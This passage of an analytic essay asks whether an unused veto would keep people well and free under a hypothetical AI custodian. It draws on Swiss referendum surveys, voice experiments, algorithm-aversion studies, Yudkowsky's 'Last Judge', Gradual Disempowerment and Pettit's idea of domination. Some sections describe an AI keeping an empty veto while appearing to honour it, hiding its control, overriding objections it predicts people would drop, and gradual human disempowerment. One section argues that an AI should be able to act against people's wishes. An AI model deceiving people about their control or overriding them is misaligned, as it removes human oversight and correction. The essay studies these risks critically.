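This makes Switzerland one of the few places where researchers can compare a right that people often use with one that they rarely use. The two political scientists analyzed 5,565 people's answers to a 2006 survey and measured use by the average number of cantonal ballot measures a year. The outcomes were satisfaction with life and satisfaction with how democracy works in Switzerland, both on a scale from 0 to 10.

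| | Satisfaction with life | Satisfaction with democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Having strong rights | No substantial benefit after adjusting for culture and economy | No clear benefit after the same adjustments |
| Using them often | No benefit | Probably a benefit of 0.4 to 0.5 points between the canton with the fewest votes and the one with the most |

The one probable benefit came from using the rights, and even that is uncertain. The researchers put the probability of a positive effect at roughly 90%, and the result depends somewhat on which other features of the cantons they adjusted for.

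It would also add very little to people's happiness. In this survey, one extra point of satisfaction with democracy went with only 0.08 extra points of satisfaction with life. If both links were causal, moving from one ballot measure a year to twelve would therefore raise satisfaction with life by about

0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 points out of 10.

By comparison, unemployed people were about 0.7 points less satisfied with life than others. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter doubt that satisfaction with democracy causes happiness, since the data fit just as well if happiness makes people think better of democracy.

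They also question the comparison with foreigners. In their survey, foreign residents were less satisfied with life than Swiss citizens by about 0.4 points, but more satisfied with Swiss democracy by about 0.5. It would be odd for foreigners to think so well of a system that excludes them if being unable to vote made them less happy. They may be less happy for other reasons, such as living far from their families.

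In *Democracy gives more satisfaction even if not used*, a Swissinfo opinion article based on his bachelor's dissertation, Rey argues that having these rights does more than using them to make citizens satisfied with democracy. However, he reports that neither effect was statistically significant after he adjusted for other factors. The effects may both be zero, so the difference between them is weak support for the headline.

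#### An unused veto can still change the law

According to Rey, politicians who know that citizens can force a vote have a reason to consider what citizens want before they pass a law. If they do this well, nobody needs to collect signatures. A lack of referendums in a canton with strong rights may therefore be a sign that the rights are working.

The right to call a referendum may lead to better laws even when it goes unused, and those laws would benefit even citizens who have never heard of the right. The noise button, by contrast, could help only through what people believed. So even if Frey and Stutzer's result had held up, it would not have shown that people feel better because they could overrule the government. To show that, researchers would have to compare cantons that have different rights but the same laws, and such cantons hardly exist.

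The number of votes held is a poor measure of how much the right to call one matters. A canton may have few votes because its politicians are careful, because its citizens are content, or because collecting the signatures is too hard. Only the last is a reason to think the right is worthless.

A citizen is also in a different position from someone with a button, because one person cannot force a referendum alone. Someone who has never signed a petition may still feel protected because other people sign them. In most cantons, then, citizens collectively use the right even if a particular person never does. The Swiss studies compare cantons where people vote on few measures with cantons where they vote on many, but not with a place where the right exists and nobody has ever used it.

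### Being heard after the decision

Many people cannot block a decision but can comment on it. In an experiment that Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990, the experimenter set a target for a task that students were about to do. Some students could give their opinion before she set it, others only after she had decided, and the rest not at all.

The students who spoke before the decision judged the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards, when their comments could no longer affect the target, still judged the procedure fairer than students with no say did. Being asked for an opinion may show people that others respect them, even if it gives them no influence.

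This supports the view that people value more in a procedure than control over its result. It is not evidence about unused control, because the students gave their opinions and could see that these would change nothing. A person who never presses an available button is in almost the opposite position, with influence they don't use. The experiment also measured judgements of fairness, and people can think a procedure is fair and still find the outcome stressful.

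Unlike the students, employees often don't know whether their opinions will be considered, because a manager may invite comments they don't intend to consider. Some researchers call this *pseudo voice*. A worker at a textile printing factory described it to them as being asked for an opinion on something the managers had already arranged.

Researchers surveyed employees at a Dutch healthcare organisation about how much opportunity they had to influence decisions, whether their manager took their input into account, how often they spoke up, and how much conflict there was in their team. Of the 325 employees they invited, 137 replied.

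Employees who had more opportunity to give their views generally spoke up more. This link was weaker among those who thought their manager ignored what they said (p = 0.015). Employees who spoke up less reported more conflict in their teams.

The survey suggests that an invitation to speak loses much of its value when people think nobody is listening. The researchers went further and concluded that an invitation can backfire, but their figures don't show this. On a scale from 1 to 7, employees rated their managers' disregard at only 2.1 on average, so few of them can have thought that consultation was a pretence. Even among employees whose rating was one standard deviation above the average, those with more opportunity to speak still spoke up slightly more. To show that an invitation does harm, the researchers would need to compare employees whose managers pretend to consult them with employees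 whose managers don't consult them at all.

The finding about conflict is even weaker, because the employees answered all the questions at the same time. Silence may cause conflict, as the researchers believe, or people may keep quiet because their team is already quarrelling.

The researchers also questioned 14 managers, who rated their own disregard for employees' views at 2.5, a little higher than the employees did (p = 0.04). The researchers took this to mean that managers deceived employees more often than the employees realised. A gap of less than half a point among so few managers is weak evidence for that, and the managers may just have judged themselves more strictly than the employees did.

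If this is true, however, some employees were content with a say that had no effect, much as people in the noise experiments might have been with a disconnected button. The researchers doubt that this could last. It might work once, but employees who keep making suggestions will notice that nothing comes of them. They may then stop believing later invitations to contribute, even sincere ones, just as people who discover that a control is a dummy might distrust other controls.

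Employees can also wrongly suspect that a manager is only pretending to consider their input. A manager may read every suggestion and adopt several, but if she never tells her staff, they have no way of knowing. The researchers therefore advise managers to show employees how their input was used, and to put up a suggestion box only if they intend to read the suggestions.

An empty suggestion box is hard to interpret for the same reason as an unpressed button. The staff may have nothing to complain about, or they may have given up on being heard. To find out which, a manager could ask the staff whether they expect a suggestion to make any difference, and check what happened to the last few suggestions.

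## Would a veto that nobody uses keep people well under an AI custodian?

Nobody lives under an AI custodian, so no experiment can answer this directly. Someone who is hopeful about the veto has to argue from the experiments with buttons and pills, roughly like this:

1. Control over something unpleasant relieves stress even in people who never use it.
2. The relief lasts for years.
3. People would go on believing that their veto works.
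4. The harm of being powerless is mainly the kind of stress that a button relieves.

If all four premises are true, a nominal veto should spare people most of the harm of living under a custodian. The third premise requires only belief, so a veto that has no effect would protect them as well as one that works.

The argument depends on all four premises being true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

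### Relief from what, and for how long?

The first premise has some support. In small experiments, people who had a way out but didn't use it persisted longer at tasks after noise, showed less bodily stress while waiting for noise, or reported fewer symptoms after caffeine. But they all faced a definite stressor, and a custodian that provided well for people might expose them to very little that is unpleasant.

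The main thing left to fear might be the custodian itself. It could decide to move people from their homes, ration something they need or stop looking after them. If Miller's minimax hypothesis is right, a veto should calm these fears especially well, because it limits how bad the custodian's decisions can get. But the veto would then mostly relieve a fear that people have only because they live under a custodian. People who trusted the custodian completely would have little fear to relieve, like the students in the caffeine experiment who were not afraid of a racing heart.

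There is no direct evidence for the second premise. A noise session lasted about 25 minutes, and someone who lived under a custodian for 50 years would have the veto about a million times as long. The Swiss surveys come closest to long-term evidence, and they show no clear benefit from merely having the right to force a vote.

Relief might fade as people forget about the veto, then return when they have something to fear. If the custodian announced that it was considering abandoning a coastal town, the residents would probably remember their veto and be glad of it. The veto would then comfort people in occasional emergencies, which is a worthwhile benefit but much smaller than the one argued for.

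### When people can adjust an algorithm

People often refuse to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its answers, even slightly.

In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. A second group had the same choice, but those who chose the model could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a third group, those who chose the model could overrule it for 10 of the 20 students. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could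 use them however they liked. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5.

People were much more likely to choose the model if they could modify its forecasts, and they made better predictions as a result. In the second experiment, the size of the changes they could make mattered surprisingly little. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted *some* control over the forecasts but did not care much about having more. In the third experiment, people who could make changes were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the algorithm was better than they were.

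People in these experiments could change one forecast after another, so the results are not evidence about control that they left unused, though they might suggest that a very limited right is enough to make people comfortable with an AI's decisions. The changes could also matter a lot, since someone who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles could at best have cut the average error from 17.5 to 7.5 and raised the bonus from $2 to $4. Being satisfied with a forecasting task is also very different from being free of stress.

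The result may even be a reason to worry about nominal vetoes. If a little control makes people more willing to rely on an algorithm, a veto could persuade them to accept a custodian they would otherwise refuse. That is good if the custodian makes better decisions than they do, as the forecasting model usually did. But the veto would also make people more willing to accept a bad custodian.

Passengers in driverless taxis are more like people with a noise button. Some of these taxis have a button that makes the car pull over, and on most trips passengers have no reason to press it. There is little published evidence on whether the button calms passengers who don't use it. Researchers could not safely hide it from half the passengers, but they could compare a large button within reach with the same option several menus deep in a phone app. Even a clear result would cover only short rides by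 people who can choose another way to travel next time.

### Would people go on believing in the veto?

People who never use a veto, like people who never press a button, get no evidence that it works. The AI custodian could describe a veto that has no effect in the same way it would describe one that works.

It would also be strange if nobody in a large population ever tried the veto. Suppose a million people each have a personal veto over decisions about their own lives, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any year. The chance that nobody uses it is about 37% in one year and about 1 in 22,000 over ten years. So if nobody has used it in ten years, general contentment is an unlikely explanation. People probably don't know how to use it, are afraid to, or think it would make no difference. In that last case, the third premise has already failed.

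An empty veto is especially fragile because one public attempt to use it could show everyone that it doesn't work. The custodian could avoid this by giving way on small matters, such as dropping a plan for a new footpath when people object. An honest custodian might do the same, so people would learn very little about whether they could also block the abandonment of a town. To find out, they would have to block something important that the custodian would otherwise have done. People with good reason to trust their veto will therefore usually have used it, or seen others use it, when a lot was at stake.

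In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a future in which people feel in control without having to believe in a veto. It is the "protector god" scenario, one of the book's 12 possible futures summarised in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017). An essentially all-knowing and all-powerful AI makes people as happy as it can, but only in ways that preserve their feeling of controlling their own destiny. It hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. At least some of their control over their future is therefore illusory, but they have no button they could test to discover this and no reason to look for one.

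In the "benevolent dictator" scenario, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. In the "zookeeper" scenario, people feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. If only people's feelings matter, the protector god seems the kindest of the three, as long as nobody proves that it exists. But if most people could be happy under an open dictator, they might not need a veto or an illusion of control to feel well. These scenarios are imagined, so we can't tell from them how people would really react.

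### A personal veto or a vote

So far the veto has mostly been personal, like a button beside each person's chair. That works for decisions that affect one person, such as whether to have an operation or allow a camera in the kitchen, but not for decisions that people share. In a town of 5,000, if each resident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of objecting to a plan and any one of them could block it, fewer than 1% of plans would go through.

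For shared decisions, people would probably have to vote on whether to use the veto. Suppose a million other people vote, a simple majority is enough to block the decision, and the share who vote to block it is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 60%. One more vote changes the result only if the others are tied, and a tie is one of about 200,000 equally likely totals, so the chance that it matters is about 1 in 200,000.

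Under Maier and Seligman's definition, a person has control if what they do changes the probability of the outcome. A personal veto that always works changes the probability of a decision going ahead from 1 to 0. In this example, one member's vote changes it by 0.000005, so each member has almost no control even though the group has full control.

A collective veto can reassure people about disasters that nearly everyone would vote to prevent. It is much less reassuring to someone whose fears the majority don't share, such as a patient in a remote village whose hospital the custodian plans to close. Most experiments on unused control gave people a button, dial or pill of their own, so their results are better evidence for a personal veto than for a vote.

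A collective veto goes unused whenever no majority wants to block anything, so a long history without vetoes is less suspicious than it would be for a personal veto. But that history doesn't show that the custodian would obey a vote to block something.

### What an effective veto can prevent

Even an effective veto gives people only the power to refuse. Suppose possible ways of running society lie on a scale from 0 to 10. The present arrangement is at 0, people most want 5, and 10 would best serve the custodian's goals. People will block any plan further from 5 than the present arrangement is.

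If the custodian proposes 9.9, the plan is 4.9 away from what people want, while the present arrangement is 5 away. People therefore have no reason to block the plan, so the veto goes unused even though it works perfectly, and they end up barely better off than before.

The veto guarantees a limit on how bad a new decision can be, as the minimax hypothesis requires, but that limit depends on what happens if people refuse. At first, they may simply keep a comfortable life. But once the custodian has run the farms and hospitals for 50 years, people who reject its plan for them may find that nobody else knows how to run them. A veto is also little help against neglect, because if the custodian stops maintaining a dam, there may be no decision to block.

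In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early proposal for a veto over a very powerful AI. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Before it started, its programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single 1 or 0.

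The Last Judge could approve or reject the outcome but not edit it. Yudkowsky thought that programmers who adjusted the result to suit themselves would in effect be taking over the world, whereas stopping the project would leave humanity no worse off. He would have allowed the programmers about three tries, but thought even one failure should make them rethink their whole strategy.

The Last Judge differs from a standing veto because nothing happens until the judge says yes, whereas a custodian subject to a veto can go ahead unless someone says no. The judge also decides only once, and nobody else has a say. Once the AI has started, not even the programmers have a special role, so the Last Judge could not give people years of stress relief from still having control.

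Yudkowsky also asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagined showing America in 2000 to Americans in 1800. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. People under a custodian might likewise block changes that their grandchildren would welcome. This is less of a problem with a standing veto, because the grandchildren could later accept what their grandparents had refused.

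In his proposal, people's main protection after the start would come from the AI's predictions. If the AI predicts that something would later horrify them, it should change course now. He also suggested requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. An AI that did this well would seldom do anything that people wanted to block. But it could overrule someone's objection because it predicted that they would agree if they knew more, so that person would not have a veto.

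### How a working veto could lose its force

A veto that works at first can also gradually stop working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any AI seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work. A state cannot treat its taxpayers, officials and soldiers too badly, because it needs them and they can refuse to cooperate.

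If AI systems did most of this work, people might keep their votes but lose the power to withhold their labour. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. They expect politicians could increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Human oversight boards might remain but find the decisions too complex to review without more AI. A state that can predict and prevent protests also has less to lose by ignoring a vote.

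These changes could weaken a veto at every stage, and it might stop working gradually rather than on a particular day. People deciding whether to block a plan would probably need an AI to explain it and to estimate what would happen if they refused. If they did block it, they would need other AI systems to carry out their decision. AI systems that supplied their news, entertainment and companions could also influence whether they wanted to block it.

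People might not notice their loss of control, either. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, the economy grows and people may be as well off as they are now, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. This could lead to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. At the start, a veto that doesn't work might keep people as calm as one that does, but they would need a working one to stop the decline.

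This argument is theoretical, because no state has ever been able to do without human labour. Oil states are only a rough guide, and Norway remained a responsive democracy after it became rich from oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. If progress stalled while institutions still needed people, a vote might keep much of its force.

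Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence democratic procedures still have over outcomes. For a veto, this could mean checking whether blocked plans stayed blocked or came back under another name. They also suggest requiring AI systems to produce work that people can understand, and developing AI delegates to argue for people's interests. But they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

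### Would people with a veto be free?

Even if the first three premises were true and people under a custodian felt perfectly well, they might still not be free. For the philosopher Philip Pettit, freedom means not being subject to someone else's will. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, explains this with Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse is not free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any time.

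In Pettit's terms, the rider *dominates* the horse. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if those affected have no control over it, even if it is well meant and does them good.

Luck sets out an argument that another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, based on this idea in 2023. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. A friendly AI far more intelligent than people could interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if it never did, so we should not want one to exist. Sparrow holds that citizens' ability to overthrow their government is the ultimate check on it, and he doubts that people could overthrow such an AI.

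One reply is that an effective veto removes the domination. Luck quotes an account on which power is arbitrary unless rules or procedures reliably give the people subject to it control over its use. An effective veto is such a procedure. If the custodian can dominate people without interfering, they can also be free of domination without using the veto. Unlike stress relief, this freedom doesn't depend on how people feel, so an ineffective veto doesn't provide it even if it comforts them.

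The reply works only if the custodian can't take the veto away. If it obeys every veto but could switch off the veto system tomorrow, people are in the same position as the horse on a loose rein. They would need a way to enforce the veto without the custodian's help, such as control over the electricity supply or the machines that carry out its decisions. Whether people could keep such control over something much more intelligent than themselves is a technical and political question that psychology can't answer. A collective veto would also leave minorities less protected than the majority.

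Luck instead replies that some domination might be acceptable. He points out that Sparrow's reasoning would also imply that we should not want a perfectly good God to exist. He imagines a future in which people, corrupted by luxury, set out to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. They destroy or dominate all other sentient life unless their AI can act against their interests, in which case it stops them. Luck thinks the future in which the AI stops them is better, even though the AI dominates people in it. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with a good AI intervening when it is right to do so.

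This reply is hard to reconcile with the first one, because people with an unlimited veto could block the intervention and continue their attack. A veto that covered only how the custodian treated its own people would avoid this. The example is also extreme, and we may be glad that an AI could stop the destruction of every other civilisation and still not want it to decide where we live. Luck himself is not very confident that a friendly AI would use its power in the right way.

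### Feeling well, having purpose and being free

The fourth premise is the weakest, because it leaves out much of what people could lose. Yudkowsky mentions *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story in which robots protect people from pain and distress but care nothing for their liberty. He considers this future a loss for humanity, although the robots prevent the kind of suffering that a button might relieve.

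People may also lose their sense of purpose, and a veto gives them very little to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to invest less in learning skills that AI systems will soon take over. In Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter's Swiss survey, unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than others. Unemployed citizens have the same right to force a vote as other citizens, so that right doesn't seem to make up for being out of work. Some of the gap may come from lost income, which a custodian could replace. People might also find purpose in raising children, playing music or looking after friends, even if nobody needed them to work.

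A veto could therefore help with one of these things but not the others. How much it helps also depends on whether it works and whether the custodian could remove it.

| | Feeling well | Having purpose | Being free in Pettit's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty veto | Perhaps, while people believe in it | No help | No |
| Effective veto that the custodian could remove | Perhaps, and people can block harmful decisions while it lasts | Little help | No |
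| Effective veto that the custodian could not remove | Perhaps, with better reason to believe in it | Little help, unless people take part in deciding when to use it | Yes, for the decisions it covers |

A custodian might do more for people's well-being by letting them make ordinary decisions, such as how to run a school or what to build in the town square. They would regularly see that their actions had effects, which they can't learn from a veto they never use. If they sometimes overruled the custodian on these matters, they would also get practice in saying no.
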